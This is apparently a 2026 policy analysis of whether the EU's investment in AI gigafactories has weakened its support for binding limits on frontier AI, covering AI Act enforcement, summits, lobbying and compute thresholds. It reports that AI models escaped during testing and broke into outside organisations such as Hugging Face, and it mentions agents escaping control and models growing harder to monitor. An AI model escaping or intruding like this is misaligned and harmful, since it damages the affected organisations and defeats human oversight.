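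On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Virkkunen revealed at a summit in Dublin that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats these requests as the first test of the rules. The Office had found the documents that the two companies supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

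The Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that the AI Office is following the technical research on loss of control.

The Commission may soon open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reported on 5 December that it planned to do so as early as that month. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported the next day that it was still assessing the companies' answers. So far, the AI Office has not fined any developer or ordered any model off the market.

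Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to impose one. The Commission took two years to fine the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after opening proceedings in December 2023.

### Doubts about the Act's reach

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, as Constantin (2026) noted in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One difficulty is that the models escaped during testing, and Article 2 exempts testing before a model reaches the market. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if the duty began only at release. The exemption also helps a developer much less if the model was already on sale.

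The duty to report incidents is also unclear. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that does little lasting damage doesn't fit this definition well. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) is less sure that OpenAI had to file the report it sent to the Commission.

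Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, which involved RubyGems, a public library of software. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific than the Act about reporting. It calls for a first report within five days if a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, though someone still has to decide what counts as serious.

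These gaps date from the original law, so they don't show that support has declined. How the EU handles them will be better evidence of its support. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, signatories including two members of Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell ask for the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. They point out that the strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much compute a developer has used. Otherwise, a developer could understate its training compute to stay below 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Office might not notice.

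### Retreat or delay?

The EU has arguably been retreating from AI regulation since February 2025. The Commission abandoned the liability directive, then promised not to pause the Act, and then proposed to pause a large part of it. Lawmakers agreed to most of the delay and added some permanent cuts. They could move the high-risk deadlines again before December 2027, and a company that expects this has little reason to prepare.

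In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained time. Her view carries some weight because she would have welcomed a real loosening of the rules. She thinks the Act regulates too much and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and she complains that the omnibus left those problems in place.

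Raposo is closer to the truth about high-risk uses. Most of the requirements remain, with later dates, and the permanent cuts are modest. But the 16-month delay is a substantial concession to companies, and it hurts people whose job or loan applications an unregulated system may reject in the meantime.

The AI Act's threshold, duties, fines and withdrawal power for frontier models are unchanged, and all of them took effect on time. The Commission lost its power to give the code general validity, and discrimination was dropped from the code's compulsory risks, but neither change affects the EU's ability to stop a model. If support is measured by laws and enforcement, premise 4 is false for the EU's domestic rules on frontier development.

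This pattern also makes the investment a less likely explanation for the omnibus, because the EU relaxed its rules on recruitment software but barely changed those on large models.

The weaker version of premise 4, that support is lower than it would have been, is harder to dismiss. After models broke into outside organisations, one might have expected the EU to propose a licence for the most capable models, or at least to close the gaps in incident reporting. The omnibus could not have included this, because Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, before the Hugging Face incident became public. The Commission could have announced a further amendment in the autumn, but Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate. She may have wanted to try the new powers before asking for more, which would be sensible after two months.

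Enforcement has also been easy in one respect. The two companies under scrutiny are American, so acting against them does not show that the EU would restrict a model in which it had invested. EUROPA, the consortium that won the Commission's frontier competition, may provide a better test. If it chooses the design that uses all the parameters at once, the model will probably pass 10^25 FLOP, and the law will presume that it has systemic risk. The Commission would then have to supervise a project that it had selected and supplied with computing time. If EUROPA chooses the mixture-of-experts design, which needs less computation, the model would probably stay below the threshold, and the Commission would have to decide whether to designate it anyway.

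## What the EU has backed internationally

No EU institution appears to have ever backed an international compute cap, training licence or moratorium, so support for those limits cannot have fallen since February 2025. The EU still backs weaker international rules, such as those on testing and incident reporting.

The Commission negotiates most of the EU's international agreements, the Council concludes them, and Parliament usually has to consent first. The European Council, where the 27 heads of government meet, sets the EU's general direction but passes no laws. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It is based in Strasbourg and has 46 member states, including the United Kingdom and Turkey.

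### Before InvestAI

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Twelve members of Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied in an open letter. They agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention but did not support the pause, and instead asked von der Leyen and President Joe Biden to hold a summit.

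In her September 2023 State of the Union address, von der Leyen quoted a warning from AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She proposed an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. In the same speech she offered start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers, so the Commission was already promoting AI safety and public computing together 17 months before InvestAI.

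The EU then joined three international initiatives:

- **The G7 Hiroshima process (October 2023):** The G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Developers should test their models, report on them publicly and protect them from theft. They should also not develop or release systems that pose substantial risks to safety, but nobody enforces this.
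- **The Bletchley summit (November 2023):** The EU and 28 countries recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and promised to cooperate on identifying the risks.
- **The Seoul summit (May 2024):** The EU and 27 countries agreed to work out shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. They were to discuss proposals before the next summit, in Paris.

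At Bletchley, von der Leyen asked for independent scientists who could evaluate AI, safety standards accepted worldwide, a procedure for reporting serious incidents, and an international alert system. She also wanted the future AI Office to have a "global vocation" and work with similar bodies abroad (von der Leyen, 2023, *Remarks of President von der Leyen*), but none of these proposals would have given anyone the power to stop a training run.

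The signatories of the Seoul agreement promised only to work on thresholds for unacceptable risks, and left open whether the thresholds would ever be binding. The agreement could have led to something stronger, because once governments have agreed which risks are unacceptable, the next question is what to do about a model that poses them.

In 2018 the European Parliament called for international negotiations on a treaty to prohibit weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Its members were evidently willing to seek a binding ban on a technology they thought dangerous enough, but this ban would not restrict the training of general-purpose models.

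### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The EU's only binding international commitment on AI from this period is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU signed it on 5 September 2024, alongside the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other countries. De La Feld (2024) reported in *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted* that von der Leyen celebrated the signing as the AI Act going global.

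The EU has since gone further than any other signatory by ratifying the convention. Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, according to the Council of Europe, whose leaflet from about that time still listed the EU's ratification as the only one.

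The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. On the June figures, it is four short. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* does not list France, Germany or Italy separately as signatories, because the EU signed on behalf of its members. The three member states will therefore probably have to come from outside the EU, perhaps Norway, Iceland or the United Kingdom. Once the convention has the required ratifications, three months must pass, and it then takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the missing four had ratified it on 5 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

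Once in force, the convention will do little to restrict frontier development. Governments must make sure their own use of AI respects human rights. They must also address the risks from private companies, but each can choose how. The EU made a declaration on this point when it ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Since the AI Act already covers companies that sell or use AI in Europe, the convention should require little or nothing new of them.

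The convention requires each party to consider whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on certain uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights or democracy. This clause applies only to uses, and each party makes its own decision. The convention largely exempts national security, as well as research and development before a system is available for use, so a company could train a model of any size without breaching it.

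The EU's ratification of the convention, fifteen months after the launch of InvestAI, is good evidence that it still wants binding international rules on AI. It shows little about whether the EU supports binding limits on frontier AI, because the convention would not constrain the gigafactories.

### The record since February 2025

The table lists the main occasions since then on which the EU could have supported a limit.

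| Occasion | What others proposed | What the EU did | Would the proposal limit frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Joint statement on open, inclusive and safe AI | Signed; not binding | No |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | No known endorsement | Possibly |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban on developing superintelligence | No known endorsement | Yes |
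| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Declaration on sharing the benefits of AI | Endorsed; not binding | No |
| Papal encyclical, May 2026 | Stricter limits on developing and using AI | Agreed, and pointed to existing law | Yes, but without details |
| G7 in Evian, June 2026 | Closer coordination on frontier AI | Joined; called for testing before release | No |
| UN dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 | Discussion of AI governance | Called for safeguards and shared science | No |
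| State of the Union, September 2026 | AI executives' call to slow down | Offered to help them | Yes, but voluntarily |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Limits on how capable AI becomes | No known reply | Yes, but voluntarily |

### Paris and the two petitions of 2025

About 60 countries and the EU signed the Paris statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The signatories committed to AI that is accessible, transparent, safe and sustainable. They did not set the risk thresholds that governments had agreed in Seoul to work on, and no later summit has set them.

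In 2024 the EU joined a plan that could have led to a limit on frontier AI, but nine months later it signed a statement with no such plan. This is the clearest decline in its international support for limits. The statement matched the shift from safety to action in von der Leyen's Paris speech.

InvestAI is unlikely to have caused the decline, however, because she launched it at the same summit, after diplomats had negotiated the statement. France, the host, had also renamed the series, changing its focus from AI safety at Bletchley to AI action in Paris. And the EU was one of dozens of participants, so the failure to set thresholds is only weak evidence of what its own negotiators wanted.

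The next two proposals came from outside government. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations called for governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human approval. A red line against self-copying could restrict frontier development, depending on how regulators tested for it. Two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, signed as individuals. Governments have less than a month left and have not agreed on any red lines.

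The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025 went further. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI.

The EU's silence on both petitions is weak evidence about its position on binding limits. Governments and international bodies rarely sign open letters, and the EU had not supported the 2023 request for a pause either. The petitions do show that binding limits were being proposed in 2025, and that support for them within the EU institutions came from individual members of Parliament.

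### New Delhi and the reply to the Pope

By February 2026 the summits had moved even further from safety. The leaders' declaration in New Delhi was mainly about sharing AI's benefits, and Virkkunen endorsed it for the EU. According to the European Commission, she also used the visit to present the Frontier AI Grand Challenge and launch a legal gateway office to connect Indian technology workers with European employers. One stated reason for the endorsement was to strengthen global AI governance, but it came with no specific proposal. Of the events on the list, this one best fits the argument about investment, because the Commission promoted a European frontier model and did not ask for a limit on any other.

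Three months later Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on protecting human beings in the age of AI. He urged all governments to impose stricter limits on the development and use of AI, and accused the big companies of idolising profit. *The EU responds to the Pope's call on AI* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026) reported that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, fully shared this vision. Regnier then told journalists that Europe already had an effective legal framework, citing the AI Act and the EU's laws on online platforms and data protection.

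He had a point about limits on use, since the AI Act bans some practices outright and lawmakers had just agreed to ban apps that digitally undress people. But the Pope had also asked for limits on development, and the Act has none that would stop a training run. Less than three weeks earlier, lawmakers had also agreed to delay the rules on high-risk uses.

When a journalist asked whether those rules would cover Palantir, an American data analysis company, Regnier declined to discuss individual firms. He insisted that the law had no loophole and that the EU would completely ban high-risk models that failed to meet its criteria. So the Commission defended its strongest existing limit, the power to keep AI off the market, and showed no interest in a stronger one.

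### Access and testing at Evian

Days before the G7 summit in Evian, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, the US government imposed a binding limit on frontier models. It ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for everyone because it would otherwise have had to check every user's nationality, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group describes a broader executive order that covered the best American models.

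European leaders mainly wanted access to Mythos, which can find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into attacks. The EU had been negotiating for its cybersecurity agency, Enisa, to use it. The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* (2026) reported that Commission and Enisa officials were still due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco the day after the summit. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, expected progress on access within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. But his prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, argued that France could not rely on the goodwill of partners who could cut off its access.

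Asking for access to a dangerous model is compatible with wanting limits on such models. Once Mythos existed, the people who defend European hospitals and banks had good reason to want it before attackers got something similar. But the request shows that European governments' main worry that week was their dependence on American models, which they had just learned Washington could withdraw.

In *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa*, von der Leyen (2026) called the safe introduction of new models the key question of the day and compared testing them with testing aeroplanes and medical devices. She proposed that G7 countries exchange information and that the independent bodies that evaluate models before release cooperate. According to Reuters, she repeated the aeroplane comparison two days later at a lunch with G7 leaders and technology executives, and praised American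 moves to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly.

Taken literally, the comparison implies a licensing system. An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, whereas the AI Act lets a developer release a model without prior approval. If the EU had proposed an equivalent for AI, it would have backed the next stricter kind of limit. But von der Leyen asked for cooperation between evaluators and did not say that anyone should be able to refuse a release. Her proposal also concerned only release. Aircraft makers build and fly prototypes before certification, and a similar rule for AI would let developers train any model.

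This was still a stronger message than those from Paris and New Delhi. The G7 leaders made a non-binding pledge to coordinate more closely on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI.

### Gigafactories on display in Geneva

In July, more than 170 countries took part in the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN members had set up the dialogue for discussion, so it could not impose limits. Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior official for digital policy, represented the EU. According to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU wanted discussions to rest on independent science and warned of a race to the bottom in which countries pursue technological advances whatever the consequences. It supported the UN's new scientific panel on AI, a body similar to one von der Leyen had proposed in 2023.

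EU representatives also used the week to promote the AI Factories and gigafactories, presenting them as part of trustworthy innovation, together with safeguards, transparency and fundamental rights. Viola heads the department that contains the AI Office and also manages the Commission's policy on supercomputers, so the same official represented both interests at the UN. This is relevant to premise 3, that the stake reaches the people who decide the EU's position on limits.

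The EU's message in Geneva does not show that its interest in investing in AI weakened its support for binding limits. The EU described the AI Act as intervening only where risks are too high or unacceptable, which is a fair summary of the law and was equally true before InvestAI.

### A slower frontier

The Commission's tone changed in September 2026. Early in the month, Virkkunen argued at a summit that the United States was reaching the same protections as Europe through its courts and state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. American officials at the summit argued the opposite. On 12 September, Amodei published his call to slow down, and four days later von der Leyen took up his phrase "pace the frontier" in her State of the Union address.

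She warned that new models could make hacking possible on an unprecedented scale and that self-improving models were a growing danger. She told Parliament that the heads of the leading companies had said it was time to slow down on such models, and that politicians should be just as clear. According to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026), the talks she promised the main developers would be about supporting what they were already doing. Stanciuc noted that she gave no date and named no companies.

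*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) collects reactions from people who follow EU technology policy. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute was unhappy that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric almost wholesale. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute found her unusually direct about the risks, but thought the speech lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for what to do if nobody could show that a system was under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with industry to loosen the EU's digital rules.

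Uuk's criticism is the most relevant here. Von der Leyen supported slowing frontier AI development, but she left companies to decide how much to slow down and offered them help instead of setting a rule. She also wanted to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluation, verification, early warning and security, which largely repeats what she had asked for at Bletchley. The main addition is verification, which could become important because governments cannot enforce a limit on training unless they can check whether developers are obeying it.

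A year earlier, *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2025) had presented European AI as essential to the continent's independence. In the later address, she argued that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to gain the most from it, and emphasised factories, hospitals and farms, though she still counted the gigafactories among her achievements. If she believes this argument, she has less reason to oppose a limit on frontier development, because she would expect it to harm Europe less than the official case for the gigafactories implies. It is also easier to call for slower development when the leading developers are foreign.

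Members of Parliament were divided. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). This objection concerns the EU's influence more than the limits themselves, and would apply equally without the gigafactories. Parliament as a whole has not taken a position on pacing.

### Dublin, and the companies' own proposals

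The 27 heads of government held their first summit devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November. António Costa, the president of the European Council, wanted them to discuss how to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and sovereignty in AI and contribute to international cooperation on governing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). The two speakers he invited were Hinton, a scientist who had called for a ban on superintelligence, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer.

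*EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the morning of the meeting that competitiveness came first on the agenda. The gigafactories came up as a problem because a fight between governments over competitiveness money in the next EU budget was holding up the plan. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) confirms that the leaders also discussed risks. The agenda is weak evidence of what governments would accept, but it suggests that they saw frontier AI mostly as something Europe lacked.

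Later that month the Commission renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels hoped for more success after Donald Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with Congress, though she expected it to take time. Virkkunen was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argued that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Neither has published terms for such an agreement, so it could contain anything from shared incident reports to a binding limit on frontier AI.

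Canada has made a more concrete proposal, an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The open letter on enforcing the AI Act also asked EU leaders to back this board. Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, both members of the European Parliament, joined the letter and so went further than Parliament as a whole, as individual members had in 2025.

Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) covered the limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November, alongside Anthropic's call for pacing. No EU institution is known to have replied to OpenAI's proposal in the first few days. Von der Leyen responded to Amodei within four days in September, but she had a major speech scheduled that week, so a short silence in December means very little.

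### How support changed

The Commission's support for slower frontier development dipped in 2025 and recovered in 2026. Von der Leyen's State of the Union addresses are easy to compare because the speaker and the occasion stay the same. She spoke of extinction in 2023, of gigafactories and independence in 2025, and of slowing down in 2026. The 2026 speech was the most favourable to slowing down, even though EuroHPC had opened the tender seven weeks earlier, which suggests that the growing public stake had not steadily weakened her support.

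The Council of the EU and the Parliament changed their positions less. Both approved the Council of Europe's convention after InvestAI, and neither has asked for a limit on training. Among the member states, France shows the clearest interest in access and sovereignty, but no EU government is known to have proposed a compute cap before or after February 2025.

The record cannot rule out the weaker version of premise 4, that support is lower than it would have been without the investment. Someone who holds this view can point out that in 2026 a pope, a Nobel laureate and the heads of the leading AI companies all wanted developers to slow down or stop, and the Commission still offered only talks and testing. But the Commission was already reluctant to go beyond testing and cooperation when it replied to the extinction warning in 2023, and the EU had no gigafactories to protect then.

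## How investment could shape regulation, in either direction

Premise 3, that the stake reaches the people who decide the EU's position on limits, is true of the European Commission. The same commissioner and department oversee both the gigafactories and the rules on frontier models, and companies behind InvestAI have asked them to postpone those rules. However, there is no known record of an official considering the gigafactories when deciding on a limit. The investment could also make strict limits easier to enforce, because it gives public bodies some control over who uses the largest computing sites, but no one has yet used that control to enforce limits.

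### One commissioner for both jobs

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, has both the gigafactories and the AI Act in her portfolio. She called the tender "a milestone" when EuroHPC opened it in July 2026, according to european.cloud (2026). Officials in the same department, DG CONNECT, work on both subjects. Its head, Roberto Viola, represented the EU in Geneva.

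Managing the gigafactories and the regulation of large models together could weaken enforcement even if nobody told the AI Office to go easy on those models. A failure of the gigafactories would be easy to see, because the programme has deadlines, sites and a budget, while the harm from failing to restrict a dangerous model may come much later or not at all. A manager responsible for both therefore has a reason to worry more about the gigafactories. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role in nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and divided its work between a regulator and a research agency. Critics had argued that the Commission could not both promote the industry and police it.

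The shared portfolio matters most for decisions that the Commission can take by itself. It can decline to investigate a developer, or decide not to designate a model as having systemic risk, without asking Parliament or the Council. It can also propose to raise the 10^25 FLOP threshold, though either could then object. New limits in the AI Act would need both to agree, so Virkkunen has less influence over those. The 27 commissioners also take major decisions together, which reduces the effect of any one commissioner's interests.

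The Commission had less control over the detailed safety rules than this suggests. The law firm King & Spalding notes that 13 independent specialists drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Officials in DG CONNECT could still influence the specialists.

In a June 2026 interview, reported in Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), Virkkunen said the EU was unlikely to buy shares in AI laboratories, an idea the Trump administration was considering. She described legislation as the EU's "main tool", followed by various kinds of funding. If the EU owned part of a laboratory, it would profit from the laboratory's growth and lose money if a regulator held back its models. As long as the EU owns no such stake, its financial motive for opposing limits stays fairly small.

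She also refused to change the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, to get Apple to release its new Siri in Europe. This shows that she will let European users go without a product to keep a rule, although the EU has not invested in Apple's product. But she told Axios that the AI Act needed no update for AI agents, four months before she called the existing rules adequate for agents that escape control. She also said that Europe needed three times as many data centres as it has. A commissioner who thinks the present rules are sufficient and wants much more computing capacity would probably defend the AI Act and show little interest in a compute cap, and she might well do so even without gigafactories to protect.

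### The request to stop the clock

General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the EU AI Champions Initiative, which pledged about €150 billion of InvestAI's €200 billion. The programme for the initiative's Paris launch included a discussion with von der Leyen. On its website, the initiative now claims more than 110 supporting organisations with 3.7 million jobs in Europe.

The initiative published an open letter to von der Leyen, Virkkunen and two other commissioners on 3 July 2025, the date given in MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). The signatories argued that unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex rules threatened Europe's AI ambitions. They wanted simpler rules for large companies as well as small ones, and a two-year pause, or "clock-stop", on the AI Act before its main obligations began.

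The request explicitly covered general-purpose models, whose developers had to start complying a month later. The signatories noted that the code of practice had still not appeared. If the Commission had agreed, the developers' duties would have begun in August 2027. If it had also delayed the AI Office's enforcement powers by two years, those powers would have begun in August 2028, and the Office could not have sent OpenAI and Anthropic its formal requests after the break-ins of summer 2026.

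So companies that supported the investment programme asked the people running it to weaken the rules on frontier models. This is the best-documented connection between the programme and those rules. But the signatories did not mention the €150 billion, the gigafactories or limits on computing power, and they did not threaten to invest less if the Commission refused. Their closest reference to the investment was to welcome the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's broader AI programme, which includes the gigafactories.

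Most of the signatories also have little reason to care about the largest training runs. The initiative's goal is for Europe to lead in applied AI, in sectors such as manufacturing, energy and defence. For Lufthansa, Carrefour or the sugar producer Südzucker, the rules on high-risk uses matter much more than a cap at 10^26 FLOP. Mistral, which trains large models, is an exception. So is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. ASML could lose many orders under a worldwide cap on computing clusters, but that would be true even if Europe built no gigafactories.

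According to MLex, the Commission had already said a month before the letter that it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance were not ready in time. It published the code a week after the letter, which removed one of the main arguments for pausing the rules on general-purpose models, and those rules took effect on schedule. Lawmakers later delayed the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, when companies had wanted 24. The lobbying may have contributed to that delay, but it did not change the date from which frontier developers had to comply.

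### Signatories and bidders

The initiative lists 58 signatories: 52 companies and six associations or similar groups. Few of them are known to have joined a gigafactory bid.

- **Skeleton Technologies**, which makes energy storage equipment, signed the letter and is apparently the Skeleton that Stan lists in the Nordic-Baltic consortium. The other four members of that consortium did not sign.
- **United Internet** signed, and it is the parent company of Ionos, the cloud company that has reportedly left Hochtief's consortium.

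In his notes on European supercomputing, Lockwood names other bidders and possible bidders, including Telefónica in Spain, Deutsche Telekom in Germany and the cloud company Scaleway in France. None of these three signed the request for a pause. So far, the companies that asked for the pause and those that want to build gigafactories are mostly different, though the overlap could grow once EuroHPC publishes the names of all the bidders.

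Some bidders would have a reason of their own to oppose a cap. Scaleway's consortium, AION, eventually wants the equivalent of 288,000 H100s, almost four times the minimum for a medium site. With the same assumptions as before, that many chips could perform

288,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 9 × 10^26 FLOP

in 90 days. A cap at 10^27 FLOP would be only just above that. AION's partners include Inria and GENCI, which are public research and supercomputing bodies, so a limit could affect French public institutions as members of a consortium and not only as its customers. AION is not known to have lobbied on frontier rules.

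Trade associations provide a more direct connection. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, signed the 2025 letter, as did its German member, KI Bundesverband. In March 2026 the Forum wrote to EuroHPC's governing board and DG CONNECT about the gigafactories. The Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) asks them to exclude consortia dominated by large non-European cloud companies, give European users priority and let governments pay more flexibly.

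The same association lobbied the Commission on both subjects, but eight months apart and without linking them. It did not ask for looser AI rules in the second letter. It also did not get everything it wanted, since EuroHPC allows American cloud companies to be anchor customers. This lobbying makes it plausible that the gigafactories affect decisions on limits, but it is far from showing that they do.

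### Governments that pay and vote

The member states that have pledged money for gigafactories also vote on AI laws in the Council. A law normally needs the support of 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The eighteen states that signed the procurement agreement have about 85% of the population, so they could adopt a law without the other nine. Blocking a law takes at least four states that together have more than 35% of the population. The five candidates for a large site (Germany, Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal) have about 47%, so they could stop a compute cap by themselves.

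That gives these governments a lot of power to oppose limits, but there is little evidence that they see the gigafactories as a reason to do so. Two of them did want to delay the AI Act in 2025. According to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, Poland raised a possible pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June, and the Czech Republic asked for a delay of at least two years. Virkkunen considered a version of the idea before the Commission ruled it out.

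Both countries are now candidates for medium sites, which looks suspicious at first. But if two countries were picked at random from the 27, the chance that both had signed the procurement agreement would be

18/27 × 17/26 ≈ 44%.

The coincidence therefore provides almost no evidence. The two governments wanted to delay the AI Act in general, and it would be stronger evidence if they had defended large training runs in particular. Also, no government had made a binding pledge for a gigafactory by then.

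EuroHPC JU gives member states no role in evaluating bids or selecting the winners, so governments cannot trade sites for support on AI rules. The official reasons are fairness and keeping the choice legally separate from the states. A government can still oppose a cap because it hopes to host a site. This remains only plausible, and it would depend on whether the ministry that pays for the computing time also helps decide how the country votes on AI.

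### Political credit

Von der Leyen's stake in the gigafactories is more reputational than financial. She promoted them in 2025 as a way to make Europe independent, so she might find it embarrassing to support a cap that would leave them without their official purpose.

This is less of a problem for her because she argued in 2026 that Europe need not develop frontier technology itself, a position Soares and Jahangir describe as a major shift. The gigafactories are also not among the three AI initiatives listed in the European Commission's summary of the address, *State of the Union 2026* (2026).

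She still wants independence. She opened her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026) by promising a Europe whose fate remained in the hands of Europeans. That promise would be hard to reconcile with a limit that applied to Europe but not to the United States, though not with one that applied to both. If political credit has any effect, it is therefore more likely to make her insist on equal treatment than oppose every limit.

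### What a gigafactory will know about its users

The gigafactories could also help governments restrict frontier development. To enforce a cap, a regulator needs to know who is training large models. EuroHPC JU's tender specifications already require each site to screen all its users, including the customers of cloud companies that rent capacity there.

Each site's Public Governance Body will monitor finances and users. Agreements with foreign users that might raise concerns about the EU's security, interests or autonomy will need its prior approval, as will major changes in a gigafactory's ownership or strategic purpose.

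Prior approval is in one way a stronger power than any in the AI Act. The AI Office can usually act only once a model is on the market, whereas a Public Governance Body could turn away a foreign developer before the developer used any of the site's chips. The body would then act much like a licensing authority, but only at its own site and for some customers.

As rules on security and sovereignty, however, they all lack something that a regulator would need to enforce a limit on frontier development.

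| Requirement | How it could help | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the AI Act | Gives the public buyers a contractual reason to insist on the Act's rules | The Act has no cap on training |
| Screening of all users | Shows who has access to large amounts of computing power | Does not require a check on the size of training runs |
| Approval of sensitive foreign users | Can stop a run before it starts | Does not cover European developers |
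| Operating data and logs kept in the EU | Makes records easier for a European regulator to obtain | Logs may not show what a cloud company's own customers are training |

The screening is also likely to differ from site to site. Bidders propose their own methods, and EuroHPC scores those methods when it compares the bids. If the Public Governance Body finds the screening too weak, it may suggest further measures, but the specifications do not say the site must adopt them.

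The most useful addition would be simple. A site has to keep accounts of computing time to bill its customers, and a regulator could use these to spot large training runs. Even at its theoretical peak, an H100 performs only 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so reaching 10^26 FLOP takes at least

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 28 million chip-hours.

A large gigafactory in its first phase, with 40,000 H100-equivalents, would need 29 days to supply enough chip time to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP. A customer that had used less chip time could not have broken the cap unless it trained with lower-precision numbers, which could halve the time required. The regulator would have to look closely only at the few customers that had used more.

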